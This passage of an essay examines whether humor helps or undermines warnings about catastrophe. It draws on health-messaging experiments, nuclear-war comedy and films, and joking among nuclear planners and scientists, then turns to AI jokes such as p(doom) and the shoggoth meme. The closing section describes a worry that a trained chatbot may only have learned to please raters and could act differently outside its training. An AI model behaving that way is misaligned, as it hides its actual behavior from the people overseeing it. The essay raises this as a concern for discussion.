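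Hu and colleagues warn in their review that humor can trivialize a health problem, especially a severe one. Xiao and Yu's experiment is an important part of their evidence, so the review is not fully independent support for its findings. The review also misreports the experiment. It says the funny video raised perceived risk and the intention to follow the rules when there were no cases, but the detailed results show neither effect. The mistake about intentions comes from Xiao and Yu's own abstract.

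None of the 32 studies followed people over time, and the review left out jokes by ordinary users, the kind Ruth tells. Professionals may be at a disadvantage when they joke. In one focus group, Australian teenage girls said that humor in written health messages was "uncool" and showed that the sender was trying hard.

### How much reach would make up for the loss

Schiro still recommends funny ads, because more people see them. "Dumb Ways to Die", an Australian ad about train safety, had more than 126 million views. Most jokes get far fewer views than that, and the laser meme, for example, had 73.

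The value of a joke's reach depends on what the joker wants. McGraw, Warren and Kan (2015), in *Humorous Complaining*, used social media posts and online reviews in six studies and found that humor helps people who want to warn or entertain others. But according to Schiro, funny complaints got less sympathy and less redress than serious ones because the joke made the problem seem harmless. Humor would therefore help a hotel guest warn other travelers about cockroaches but make a refund less likely. Someone worried about AI might likewise joke to the public but write seriously to a minister.

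If a funny warning raises each viewer's concern less than a serious one does, it must reach more people to produce the same total increase. For illustration, a warning that raises concern 80% as much needs 1.25 times as many viewers (1 ÷ 0.8). One that is half as effective needs twice as many, and one that is a tenth as effective needs ten times as many.

In Xiao and Yu's experiment, people who watched the funny video scored 11% lower on perceived risk than people who watched the serious one. Showing the funny video to about 13% more people would not make up the difference, because people who saw neither video would also have thought the virus somewhat dangerous, and only the increase above that level counts as an effect of the video. The experiment had no group that saw neither video, so the numbers in the first column below are invented.

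| Perceived risk without any video (assumed) | Increase from serious video | Increase from funny video | Audience the funny video needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 1.46 | 0.84 | 1.7 times as large |
| 4.5 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 2.8 times as large |
| 4.8 | 0.66 | 0.04 | 16.5 times as large |
| 5.0 | 0.46 | −0.16 | No audience is large enough |

In the last row, the joke leaves people less concerned than if they had seen nothing, so every additional viewer makes matters worse. Reaching more people helps only if the joke raises concern at least a little. If Schiro's pooled results are right and a funny warning works about as well as a serious one, any additional viewers are a gain. A joke like the overlords line, which gives no reason to worry, could easily belong in the last row.

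The calculation also counts a small increase in concern among many people as equal to a large increase among a few. That is reasonable for a petition, which needs a lot of signatures from mildly concerned people, but less so for persuading someone to spend a career on the problem.

### People who would have looked away

These experiments may underestimate how useful funny warnings are, because the researchers made sure that everyone saw the message. Outside a laboratory, someone who dreads the subject can scroll past a warning that shows a crying child. That person might watch a funny one with a grizzly bear, and would otherwise see no warning.

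Even people who watch a frightening message may protect themselves from it. Schiro describes research showing that when a message scares people but offers no way to deal with the danger, they tend to manage their fear instead, for instance by telling themselves that it won't happen to them. Two meta-analyses found that people's confidence in their own ability to act was the most important predictor of a useful response. This is a problem for serious warnings about AI doom, since Tom would have trouble naming anything he could do about it. He might leave an earnest lecture more frightened and more determined to believe that it was nonsense.

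The best example of humor helping with this comes from research cited by Xiao and Yu, in which funny announcements encouraged people to examine themselves for cancer by making them less anxious about the exam. However, those people had a specific task they were afraid of doing. Tom hasn't thought of writing to a politician about AI, so he isn't afraid of it, and a joke that only calms him down won't give him the idea.

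Several meta-analyses cited by Schiro found that frightening messages work on average. The argument that people look away from them is therefore much stronger for people who already avoid the subject than for those who would have listened to a serious warning.

### Whom the warning mocks

A funny warning can make fun of the danger, its victims, or the people who ignore it. None of these experiments compared the three directly, but they offer some clues.

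Jokes about victims seem the riskiest. Students who had to explain why the texting driver's tombstone was funny found the ad more offensive than those who explained why it was serious. Warren and McGraw (2016), in *When Does Humorous Marketing Hurt Brands?*, found that ads whose jokes have specific targets are riskier for brands, and an organization that warns about AI also has a reputation to lose.

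Schiro suggests that mocking people for risky behavior might make a problem seem bigger. The idea comes partly from research on 194 anti-smoking ads, which found that adolescents dismissed the danger to their health but not the danger of looking bad to others. But the official in Xiao and Yu's study mocked people for risky behavior, and his audience still thought the virus was less dangerous.

Making fun of false beliefs has worked better. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which humorous corrections made people less likely to believe misinformation about contraception and the HPV vaccine. In one of the vaccine experiments, people who were already convinced the vaccine was safe responded best. Jokes about people who dismiss AI doom may similarly appeal most to people who already fear it.

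Health campaigns don't make fun of the people who warn about drunk driving, so these experiments provide little evidence about ridicule like Newport's comparison to dinosaur fences. Discounting ridicule would have the opposite effect, because a listener who dismissed Newport's comparison as just a joke would be ignoring an attack on the warning. He might end up more worried about AI than if he had taken the joke seriously.

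## The record of nuclear war comedy

Experiments on humor usually follow people for an hour, or at most a few weeks. Americans joked about nuclear war for decades, and historians can compare the jokes with opinion polls and protest marches from the same years. They can't isolate the effect of a joke as an experiment can. But nuclear war is probably the most like AI doom of all the threats a whole country has joked about, because many people thought it could kill almost everyone.

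### A cheerful song about everyone dying

The mathematician and songwriter Tom Lehrer set *We Will All Go Together When We Go* (1958) to a tune as rousing as a revival hymn. In it, he consoles people who find funerals sad. If the bomb that kills you also kills your friends and neighbors, nobody will be left to grieve. The insurers at Lloyd's of London will keep their money, and nearly three billion people, roughly the world's population at the time, will become "hunks of well-done steak".

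Lehrer's song is gallows humor in the strict sense, since the singer expects to burn along with his audience. He takes comfort in the thought that the world will end when he does, whereas Freud's resigned prisoner could tell himself that it would carry on.

Silverman's (2025) obituary of Lehrer describes his method as pretending to embrace what he detested. In this song, he pretends to share the official habit of finding a bright side to nuclear war. Every spring from 1951 to 1961, New Yorkers had to take shelter during a mock attack, and anyone who refused risked up to a year in prison, according to 20th Century History Songbook's *The Atomic Scare*. The drills implied that people who followed instructions might live. In Lehrer's song, nobody survives, and the consolation is that everyone dies together. In OPB's *Tom Lehrer Live In Copenhagen 1967*, he introduces the song as "guaranteed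 to cheer you up" and then dedicates it to President Johnson.

Lehrer doubted that songs like this changed anyone's mind. At 72, he told The A.V. Club in the interview *Tom Lehrer* that satire was "titillating the converted", not even preaching to them, and that only people who already agreed with him came to his concerts. He liked to quote the comedian Peter Cook's sarcastic remark that the satirical Berlin cabarets of the 1930s had done so much to stop Hitler. But he thought that comedy keeps people sane, and that hearing others laugh can show someone with private doubts that they aren't alone. Obrdlik believed something similar about jokes under occupation.

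### What *Dr. Strangelove* mocked

Stanley Kubrick first planned a serious film of Peter George's novel *Two Hours to Doom*, in which a deranged American general sends bombers to attack the Soviet Union and the world narrowly escapes destruction. He and the writer Terry Southern instead made it a comedy in which the world ends.

In *"Dr. Strangelove" at 40* (2004), the historian Paul Boyer explains the logic behind the film's plot. Under nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because it expects a devastating counterattack, so each must convince the other that it would retaliate even if a first strike killed its leaders. Strategists had proposed letting lower-ranking officers order the counterattack, or building a "doomsday machine" to launch it automatically. Both arrangements make some sense as ways to prevent a war. In the film, the Americans have adopted the first and the Soviets the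 second. General Jack D. Ripper, who worries about communists and his "precious bodily fluids", uses his authority to start a war, and one of his planes gets through and sets off the doomsday machine, which kills everyone.

The film also mocks the men in charge, often with little exaggeration. General Turgidson assures the president that a nuclear exchange would kill "no more than 10 to 20 million". Boyer identifies the line as a direct paraphrase of Herman Kahn, a strategist at the Air Force-funded RAND Corporation. Curtis LeMay, the head of the American bomber force, told a government commission in 1957 that he would strike first if a Soviet attack looked likely. When someone reminded him that this wasn't national policy, he replied, "but it's my policy."

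The Air Force insisted that no regional commander could start a war alone, and Kubrick put a disclaimer to that effect in *Dr. Strangelove*. Fifty years later, the journalist Eric Schlosser, quoted in The Nation's *This Week in 'Nation' History*, wrote that American officers did have that ability, which makes the film's premise more accurate than the Air Force's assurance.

In *Fallout* (1998), Boyer connects *Dr. Strangelove* to the medical and civil defense experts who insisted that, with proper planning, a nuclear war wouldn't be so bad. He calls this thinking "crackpot realism," a phrase he borrows from the sociologist C. Wright Mills. The film contains enough real strategy that Lindley wrote a guide to teaching with it, *What I learned since I stopped worrying and studied the movie* (2009). The overlords joke has too little content to support a class on AI risk.

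Critics argued at the time about whether nuclear war should be funny. Bosley Crowther of The New York Times called *Dr. Strangelove* a "shattering sick joke" and asked what it proved, according to Quincy Institute's *On Missing Dr. Strangelove*. The philosopher Lewis Mumford replied in a letter, quoted in Aphelis' *Early brainstorming on titles and subtitles for Dr. Strangelove*, that the sickness was in a democracy that had adopted its nuclear policy without open debate.

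Pauline Kael had a more practical complaint, that artists' warnings about total annihilation "never tell us how we are supposed to regain control". *Seriously Strange* (The Dish, 2014) quotes her and disagrees, arguing that a popular artist has no duty to supply solutions. That is a fair defense of the film as art, but Kael was asking whether the film worked as a warning, and research on frightening messages supports her concern that people need some idea of what to do.

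But earnest films have the same problem. In 1959, President Eisenhower's civil defense director told the cabinet that *On the Beach*, a drama about the last survivors of a nuclear war, was harmful because it left people feeling utterly hopeless.

### The same story without the jokes

Sidney Lumet's *Fail Safe* came out later in 1964 than *Dr. Strangelove*, from the same studio and with nearly the same plot, but without jokes. Criterion describes *Dr. Strangelove* as the more financially successful of the two, and Boyer writes that *Fail Safe* "did not capture the public imagination".

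*Dr. Strangelove and the Psychology of Comic Distance* compares the two films to explain how Kubrick got people to laugh at their own annihilation. Drawing on benign violation theory, it argues that in both storytelling and style, Kubrick consistently chose whatever put more psychological distance between the audience and the events. The characters' names are an obvious example, because it is hard to feel that a man called Jack D. Ripper is about to kill your family. The paper doesn't test how either film affected its viewers.

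The two films are weak evidence that jokes help a warning reach more people. Anyone who saw *Fail Safe* after *Dr. Strangelove* already knew the story as a farce, and the films also differed in director, cast and script. Boyer's earlier article, *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), also lists *Fail Safe* with *Dr. Strangelove* among the nuclear films that attracted large audiences.

### Dissent or numbness

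According to BookerHorror's *Dr. Strangelove*, the film captured early-1960s America so well that the historian Margot Henriksen named her book *Dr. Strangelove's America*. Henriksen treats black humor as a form of dissent. On that view, people who laughed at the generals were giving up some of the deference that had let experts make nuclear policy without them. Mumford also complained about experts making policy this way.

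*The Last Laughs of Doomsday Humor* (2020), a chapter of literary criticism, makes the related argument that nuclear war was too large to imagine, and that American black humor after Hiroshima was an attempt to find a form that could both convey the violence and criticize it. It calls the result "atomic laughter", a "shattering" laughter that occurs within these works and that they also provoke in their audiences. The theory comes from a close reading of *Dr. Strangelove*, so it can show that the film invites such a laugh, but not how many viewers laughed that way.

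In *Remember! It's Only a Movie!*, Overpeck (2012) criticizes most scholarship on nuclear films for assuming that the films affected audiences. He cites a historian who admitted it was unclear whether early nuclear films had worked as propaganda, but then asserted that they "must have had an effect on the audience".

The opposing view is that people laughed because they had stopped feeling the danger. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who had studied survivors of Hiroshima, wrote of "psychic numbing", a reduced capacity to feel. Activists adopted the phrase, and in 1983 one group hoped its public forums would release the political energy trapped behind people's numbness and despair. Jerome Frank, who wrote about the psychology of the arms race, emphasized denial, or keeping painful facts out of awareness. He thought habituation reinforced denial, because all living creatures stop noticing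 a stimulus that never changes. The student essay *How We Learned to Stop Worrying and Forget the Bomb* (Smart, 2017) uses Frank's ideas to explain why Americans lost their fear.

People can become numb to nuclear war or deny its danger without joking about it. Blaming comedy requires the further claim that laughing at the bomb makes it more familiar or less painful to ignore. Smart comes close to making this claim about the *Fallout* video games, which surround nuclear ruins with 1950s diners and a grinning mascot. In her view, the games encourage players to scoff at the naive people of the past and to feel that nuclear war belongs to history. That may be true, but the games appeared decades after the loss of attention that most needs explaining.

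Some nuclear comedy also mocked people who worried about the bomb. In *TV and the Bomb* (2018), Wissner describes a 1961 episode of the sitcom *The Many Loves of Dobie Gillis* in which Dobie's friend Maynard runs around warning everyone that the bomb might kill them and shouting "boom boom ker-boom!" Maynard is an earlier version of the man with plans for dinosaur fences. Wissner counted 150 episodes of American television fiction between 1950 and 1969 that mentioned the bomb, so *Dr. Strangelove*, which was unusually sharp, was only a small part of what people saw.

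### What the dates rule out

The table lists some of the comedy alongside protest and public concern. Most of the figures in the first three rows come from Boyer's 1984 article.

| Years | Comedy | Protest and public concern |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–1960 | Lehrer's song (1958) | 64% of Americans name war as the most urgent national problem (1959); thousands attend an anti-nuclear rally at Madison Square Garden (1960) |
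| 1961–1963 | Maynard's panic on *Dobie Gillis* (1961) | Berlin and Cuban missile crises; partial test ban treaty (1963) |
| 1964–1965 | *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) | The Student Peace Union disbands after 25 delegates attend its convention (1964); 16% name war as the most urgent problem (1965) |
| 1970s | *Saturday Night Live* sketch about Lucy working in a bomb factory (1977) | Little public attention for most of the decade |
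| 1981–1982 | London anarchists reprint Lehrer's song in a songbook (1981) | Hundreds of thousands march in New York (1982) |

*Dr. Strangelove* can't have started the collapse in public concern. The Senate ratified the test ban treaty in September 1963, and by January 1964, the month the film opened, the editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists wrote that the public's acute concern had not lasted. Lehrer's song didn't prevent protest either. The Madison Square Garden rally took place two years after he published it.

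There are better explanations for the decline. In Studio C Chicago's *Paul Boyer*, Boyer says that the treaty and later arms talks gave millions of Americans the sense that the issue was under control, and that Vietnam and Watergate then took over the news. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* adds that many activists were exhausted. According to History News Network's *The Anniversary the Media--and President Bush--Ignored*, the protests had also rattled President Kennedy, who delayed new atmospheric tests for eight months and worked hard to get a treaty. This success was only partial, since both superpowers kept building weapons rapidly, but it may have reassured people more than any joke did.

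The film may have helped people stay calm after 1964, or it may have kept a little concern alive through the quiet years. The dates fit both possibilities, but they do show that a society can laugh at a threat and march against it in the same few years, sometimes using the same song. Nobody recorded whether the song made people more or less likely to march.

### An earnest film that researchers did measure

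Nobody seems to have surveyed people before and after they saw *Dr. Strangelove* or heard Lehrer sing. The surviving evidence is mostly box-office news, reviews and letters. *Stars and Letters* (2024) quotes a letter from June 1964 in which a Mrs Dobbs in Florida told Kubrick that his film was "despicable". The best measurements concern *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Its director, Nicholas Meyer, said he wanted to "clobber" his audience over the head, and roughly 100 million Americans watched it on 20 November 1983.

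In *Before and after The Day After*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) ran random national telephone surveys on the evening of the broadcast, before and after it aired. They also looked at how many people contacted the White House, Congress, the network, counseling services and anti-nuclear groups. The film didn't transform people's views of weapons or nuclear war, and no new movement followed. The one surprise was a rally-round-the-flag effect that helped President Reagan. Overpeck reports that Meyer had told journalists the network was spending millions to call Reagan a liar.

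Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found larger effects by asking more personal questions. They surveyed households two weeks before the film and again afterwards. In the second survey, people thought their chances of surviving a nuclear war were lower, wanted less to survive one, and had less faith that their political actions could help prevent it. Yet they were also more likely to say they would act against nuclear war, especially if they had watched the film. Many of the changes also appeared in people who hadn't watched it, which suggests that weeks of public argument caused some of them. The two sets of results are compatible, because a person can feel worse and resolve to do more without changing their mind about arms policy.

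Some people joked anyway. Overpeck quotes a University of Kansas student, one of the local extras, who planned to "curl up with my teddy bear and watch the end of the world". The hotlines set up for distraught viewers received few calls.

The film may have mattered more for its effect on Reagan than for its effect on the other 100 million viewers. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that it left him "greatly depressed", and the television producer David Craig, interviewed in GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023), has written a book arguing that it helped end the Cold War. However, Overpeck finds no immediate effect on Reagan's foreign policy, and Reagan went ahead with placing new missiles in Europe.

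These results are a useful baseline for judging the comedies. An earnest, frightening film with an enormous audience and an organized movement behind it barely changed opinion on nuclear policy. If *Dr. Strangelove* also failed to change opinion, its jokes weren't necessarily the reason.

### A danger nobody has photographed

The audiences of Lehrer and Kubrick knew what had happened to Hiroshima, had practiced taking shelter, and had read in 1959 that radioactive strontium was turning up in milk. Even people who disagreed about nuclear policy imagined the same mushroom cloud, so a satirist could mock the policy without first describing the disaster.

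AI has caused no disaster comparable to Hiroshima, and people who hear "AI doom" may picture robot soldiers, paperclip factories or nothing in particular. A sitcom could suggest that Maynard worried too much about the bomb, but not that he had made it up. People who ridicule warnings about AI can suggest that the danger is invented. A satirist who takes the warnings seriously would first have to explain the danger, as Kubrick had to explain the doomsday machine, but Kubrick could point to real nuclear weapons.

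*Dr. Strangelove* has gradually lost its original audience. Doherty (2024) suggests in *'Dr. Strangelove' Was a Nightmare Comedy. Time Forgot the Nightmare Part* that after sixty years the film is still hilarious but may no longer frighten anyone who didn't live through that time. Tom hears the paperclip joke much as those later viewers watch the film.

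## Jokes among people who work on the danger

Both the strategists Kubrick mocked in *Dr. Strangelove* and the physicists who built the first atomic bomb joked about nuclear war. They had some control over what happened next, so the effect of the joking on them matters more than its effect on a cinema audience. Joking may have let them carry on with dangerous work without dwelling on the danger, or it may have kept the danger in conversation at places where a solemn objection would have sounded naive. Observers of nuclear work have found some support for both ideas. People who build AI also joke about catastrophe, but they made their best-known jokes in public, so those jokes reveal less about how colleagues talk to each other.

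### Fermi's bets

In the early hours of 16 July 1945, physicists and generals waited in the New Mexico desert for Trinity, the first test of an atomic bomb. According to *The Trinity Test*, an archived US government history, the physicist Enrico Fermi tried to break the tension by offering wagers on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that designed the bomb, had bet ten dollars against a colleague's pay for the month that it wouldn't work at all.

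Physicists on the project had once seriously worried about burning the atmosphere. In 1942, they discussed whether an atomic explosion could set off a runaway reaction in the air. According to Central New Mexico Community College's *Testing the Bomb*, Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, decided not to go ahead if calculations put the chance of ignition above about three in a million. The question was still open in the autumn of 1944. Eventually Hans Bethe, the head of the theoretical division, calculated that the test would not ignite the atmosphere. Kenneth Bainbridge, who directed the test, recalled, "We all put our faith in Bethe."

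Fermi was therefore joking about a danger that his colleagues believed they had ruled out. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* says that he was mocking Edward Teller, the physicist who had raised the concern, which makes the bets ridicule as well as gallows humor. In an oral history passage reposted on Slashdot, Leslie Groves, the general in charge, recalls becoming "a bit annoyed with Fermi". The historian James Hershberg qualifies the story with "supposedly" in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties*, but both Groves and Bethe remembered the bets.

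Not everyone at the site was as confident as Bethe. The physicist Emilio Segrè later described his terror that the atmosphere would catch fire. James Conant, the president of Harvard, found the flash much longer and brighter than he had expected. CounterPunch's *Trinity Bomb Test* (2025) quotes his account from the next day, which says his first thought was that the ignition of the atmosphere, "jokingly referred to a few minutes earlier", had actually happened. The joking evidently hadn't persuaded Conant that the danger was imaginary, and it may have put the idea back in his head. But he watched the test anyway. The bets may have kept people talking about the danger, but the talk made no difference that morning, perhaps because Bethe's calculation had already settled the matter for the people in charge.

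### Shoe factories and baby rattles

Forty years later, the college teacher Carol Cohn attended a two-week summer workshop on nuclear strategy. The calm of the discussions disturbed her so much that she stayed for a year at the university center that ran it, joining in the group's life in order to study it. *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987) describes charming, decent men whose gallows humor startled her, and who "regularly blew up the world while standing and chatting over the coffee pot".

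One of their jokes was about the aircraft from which the president was supposed to command a nuclear war. They pronounced its initials, NEACP, as "kneecap". Few of them believed that the president would have time to board it, or that its communications would work if he did. Cohn thought this derision was what allowed them to discuss the plane seriously. Someone who notices that a plan is absurd would normally have to object or keep quiet, but a joke lets him show that he has noticed and then continue the discussion.

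This account clearly explains how joking might help people continue with work they have reason to doubt. But Cohn also heard humor that carried a real objection. A former Pentagon target analyst told her that plans for a limited nuclear war were ridiculous because the whole thing was "a pissing contest", in which each side would use everything it had. Cohn pointed out that his phrase also made the war sound like boyish mischief.

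The sociologist Lynn Eden interviewed military officers who drew up the detailed American war plans. They worked three stories underground at an Air Force base near Omaha, in offices that insiders called the "mole hole". They matched warheads to targets to achieve a set level of destruction, such as a 90% chance of severe damage to a certain class of factory. Their formulas included buildings and weapons but not people.

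In *U.S. Planning for Pandemics and Large-Scale Nuclear War* (Eden, 2020), former targeting officers talk about Soviet targets as if they were makers of toys and ping pong paddles. One explained the planning rules by supposing that he had orders to destroy the Soviet Union's ability to play ping pong. There might be only one or two "paddle manufacturers", so he would have to hit those. If the orders were to attack "toy production", he could choose to hit the "makers of baby rattles" and leave some other toy factories alone. Another officer said that when planners noticed a weapon would also destroy something they hadn't meant to hit, they added it to the plan if the rules allowed it and made remarks about how unhappy this would make Soviet children.

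Eden interpreted these jokes in two ways. The officers could use them to tell themselves that none of this was real, since nobody has a military reason to bomb a toy factory. But she gave more weight to the opposite meaning, that the officers were admitting the weapons would destroy far more than the official categories suggested. The toys and rattles were reminders of the children whom the formulas left out. Joking let the officers say "what cannot be said otherwise" and show one another that they were still decent people.

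The officer may also have used a made-up example because the real targets were secret and he needed something he could safely tell an outside researcher. That doesn't explain why he picked baby rattles, but Eden collected these jokes in interviews, not by listening to officers at work, so they may not show how officers joked with each other.

Both researchers came across a phrase that shows how hard such humor is to interpret. A defense analyst remarked wryly to Cohn, "The Air Force doesn't target people, it targets shoe factories." In a footnote, she reasoned that shoe factories probably represented a real kind of target, because an army needs boots and the analyst was a precise man who had seen the target list for at least two decades. Eden lists "shoe factories" alongside ping pong balls as an example of planners' humor. They could both be right. But since two experienced observers took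 the same phrase so differently, it is no surprise that many students couldn't tell what Stephen Colbert believed.

Eden names humor as only one of five things that made it possible for the officers to finish the plans. The other four were that they believed the plans would deter a war, they did not intend to kill civilians, dissent could end a military career, and the mathematics took up their attention. One official told Eden that it was hard to work at all in the first weeks, and that at a certain point anyone doing the job has "to stop thinking about what executing one of those options really means".

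### Losing sight of the victims

Cohn went through something similar. Within weeks, she was surprised to find that talking about nuclear weapons was fun. Submarine-launched cruise missiles were "slick'ems" and ground-launched ones were "glick'ems", and she enjoyed being one of the few people who could rattle off such words. The more she took part in these conversations, the less frightened she was of nuclear war. She could discuss the weapons for days without thinking about the people they would burn to death.

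Some of the people around her used the vocabulary with self-conscious irony, but she thought they still enjoyed it. An ironic tone may therefore not keep speakers at a safe distance from what they are saying.

However, Cohn attributed most of the change to the language as a whole rather than to its humor. The language was abstract, gave its speakers a feeling of control, and described war from the point of view of those using the weapons. When she asked her questions in plain English, the men treated her as ignorant or simpleminded, and saying "peace" marked a person as a soft-headed activist. She quotes a serious argument that, under a certain balance of missiles, a country that struck first would end up "worse off" than its victim because it would have fewer missiles left. The argument contained no joke, but it still ignored the people in the other country, which, as Cohn points out, would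 have just been hit by perhaps a thousand nuclear bombs.

Cohn's account is good evidence that a critic of nuclear strategy can lose her horror of it surprisingly fast. But her companions, vocabulary and daily work all changed in the same year, so she had no way to separate the effect of the jokes from the effect of everything else.

Colleen Larkin, who studies nuclear strategy, reconsidered the article almost four decades later in *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited* (2025). She recalls reading Cohn as an undergraduate and taking the vocabulary as a dare. She mastered it and now describes herself as "inoculated". She has caught herself feeling frustrated with newcomers who recoil from the jargon, although she thinks recoiling is probably the most normal response.

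But Larkin is more forgiving than Cohn. She thinks "some compartmentalization is probably necessary" for people who study nuclear war every day, and that most people in the field want to reduce the danger. The nearest thing to a fistfight she has seen among nuclear professionals was over the morality of civilian deaths in a "limited" nuclear exchange, so their fluency in the jargon had not removed their moral feelings. She leaves to future research how the language affects policy and whether it makes leaders more willing to use the weapons. Her essay is about jargon, not jokes, so it can't show that joking has any of these effects either, but it does suggest that someone can grow used to terrible subjects and still care about them.

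### Many private doubts at Livermore

*Nuclear Rites* (Gusterson, 1996) explores the dark humor, secrecy and emotional discipline of the scientists who designed nuclear weapons at the laboratory in Livermore, California. Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist, moved there in 1987 to study them. He had no security clearance and could go no further into the laboratory than the cafeteria, so he could not hear the jokes scientists told in design meetings. Instead he shared houses with employees, went to their churches, drank in the local bars and played on the laboratory's baseball and basketball teams, where he could hear the jokes they told after a game. A review by Yee (1998), also titled *Nuclear Rites*, points out that secrecy forced him to base the book on interviews rather than participant observation.

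MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* reports that the anthropologist was surprised to find that the scientists did not fear the weapons they made. They told him that nobody would ever use the weapons and that they had no nightmares about nuclear war. If that was true, their dark humor can't have been mainly a way to relieve fear, and it wasn't gallows humor in the strict sense, because they didn't think they were in danger.

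People who work on a danger may have been calm before they joked about it. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997) retells Gusterson's account of three scientists who had watched bombs explode above ground. One called the result interesting and spectacular. Another was stunned and had misgivings about his work from then on. The third crouched in terror and wet himself, and he eventually stopped working on such weapons. If frightened people tend to leave, an observer who arrives later will find a cheerful group and may overestimate how much humor contributes to their cheerfulness.

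In his talk *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?*, Gusterson says he asked each scientist whether they had thought about the ethics of the job. Again and again, they told him he was lucky to be talking to them, because they thought about it and their colleagues didn't. He concluded that many of them were thinking about it, but that the laboratory gave them no space to think about it together.

The scientists at Livermore had plenty of dark humor, but apparently they still didn't find out that their colleagues had thought about the same questions. This counts against the idea that dark humor helps people keep talking about a danger, and against Tom Lehrer's hope that hearing others laugh would show people with private doubts that they weren't alone. Perhaps the scientists joked about the danger but not about whether they should be doing the work.

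A survey that asked each scientist only about their own views would have missed this, but fieldwork is good at finding such things. An observer who stays for months can also record who jokes with whom, what they never joke about, and what they do after they stop laughing. It is much harder to establish why people joke. Scientists at both main American weapons laboratories often described the bomb as a baby, and one academic attributed this to men's envy of childbirth. In an interview with Helen Caldicott, an antinuclear campaigner, Gusterson wondered whether the scientists were trying to say that they were really about life and not killing. The scientists told him that people talk like this about any creative work, and a longer stay in Livermore would not have shown him who was right.

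Observers also change. Gusterson had been an antinuclear activist who expected to die in a nuclear war, but by the time he published his book he regarded the scientists' work as important and honorable. He may have come to understand the scientists better, or he may have lost some of his fear, as Cohn did, and a reader can't easily tell which.

### Water pistols and a melting reactor

The best case for joking at work comes from Finland, where the anthropologist Vincent Ialenti spent almost three years among nuclear experts. In an article for Nautilus, he describes the Summer Games, a retreat for nuclear professionals under 35. One year, participants pretended a beach ball was a melting reactor core and cooled it with water pistols. In another event, they played terrorists and fired a slingshot at a box with a reactor painted on it. At the 2013 games, the reactor was a candle inside a glass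 container, and each team had a bucket of water and five spoons to cool it from about 16 feet away. One team threw the whole bucket, which put out the candle but smashed the glass that stood for the containment building.

An organizer told Ialenti that they treated nuclear risks playfully at the retreat because they had to treat them sternly every day at work. Ialenti argues that such games are a powerful way to raise morale. He bases this on what he saw and what people told him rather than on measurements of morale before and after. Still, it is a reasonable explanation of why people enjoyed themselves.

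The Finns' joking also looks safer than that of Cohn's strategists for two reasons. The Finns set aside a few days for it, away from the office, while the strategists made fun of plans as they worked on them. Nuclear engineers, like firefighters, also joke about a danger that their job is to reduce, whereas the strategists who made fun of "kneecap" were planning a war in which the president would be aboard it.

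### Great companies in the meantime

Some people who work on AI are more like the engineers and others more like the strategists. After joking about a disaster, a safety researcher goes back to trying to prevent it, while a developer goes back to making the system more capable, which may bring the disaster closer if the warnings are right. The same joke could therefore have different consequences for each of them.

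Sam Altman made the best-known joke by an AI developer in 2015, before he became one, when he was the head of Y Combinator, a company that invests in startups. In an interview at an Airbnb conference, he predicted that AI would probably end the world, but that until then "there'll be great companies". As with Fermi's bet, the reward in the joke would be worthless once the world had ended. Business Insider reported the interview in *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm* (2015).

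*Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’* (Galef, 2015) reports that Altman also said in the interview that if he were President Obama, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to research and development on AI safety. He had also recently invested in a company doing such research. Galef, writing for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, treated the quip as frankness and a sign that Altman took the danger seriously, and joked about running advertisements for Altman as president.

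Later that year, Altman helped found OpenAI. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Sam Altman* revisits the line about a decade later and notes how far the value of AI companies has risen. The line reads differently now that Altman runs one of the great companies, which illustrates Paul Lewis's point that a gallows joke depends on who tells it. As in the jokes about "kneecap", he acknowledged something absurd and then carried on. But he could have founded OpenAI without making the joke, and one remark on a stage is poor evidence of what made the decision easier for him.

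People who work on AI also joke with numbers. A person's p(doom), a name that imitates probability notation, is their stated probability that AI leads to catastrophe. People often ask for the number half in jest, as small talk. Some answers are serious, such as Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20%.

The half-joking form probably makes it easier to talk about the danger. Someone who would feel foolish announcing that humanity may soon die out can casually say "about 15%", and a colleague who disagrees can give a different number without starting a quarrel. But the number can also end the conversation, even though two people who both say 15% may have in mind different disasters or different periods, such as the next ten years and the next hundred. A percentage also sounds calculated, so it may give people the false sense of mastery that Cohn noticed in herself.

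The bottom of Hinton's range is more than 30,000 times as high as Compton's limit for Trinity, which was three in a million. The figures differ in kind, because physicists could calculate what heat does to air, while a p(doom) is a personal judgment about many years of technology and politics. More importantly, Compton attached a decision to his number, whereas people who exchange p(doom)s at a party commit themselves to nothing. Asking for someone's p(doom) would be more serious if people also asked each other how high the number would have to be before they stopped.

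### The monster with a smiley face

The shoggoth meme is more technical. In H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, shoggoths are huge, shapeless creatures that rebelled against the masters they served. The meme, which began circulating in late 2022, shows a shoggoth covered in eyes and tentacles, holding up a small smiley face as a mask.

The picture refers to how companies make chatbots. They first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Since the text comes from all sorts of people, the model learns to continue a sermon, a physics paper or a death threat, and nobody fully understands how it does so. They then train it further, partly by having people rate its answers, until it usually responds like a helpful and polite assistant. The monster represents the model after the first training, and the smiley face represents what the later training adds.

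The worry is that the people rating the answers see only the model's behavior. A model could earn good ratings because it has become reliably helpful, or because it has learned what raters like, and it might act differently in situations its training didn't cover. Raters can't tell which has happened from friendly answers alone. The drawing exaggerates this worry in two ways. It puts something sinister behind the mask, when people don't know what is there. It also makes the later training look like a thin covering, although how deeply that training changes a model is a question for experiments.

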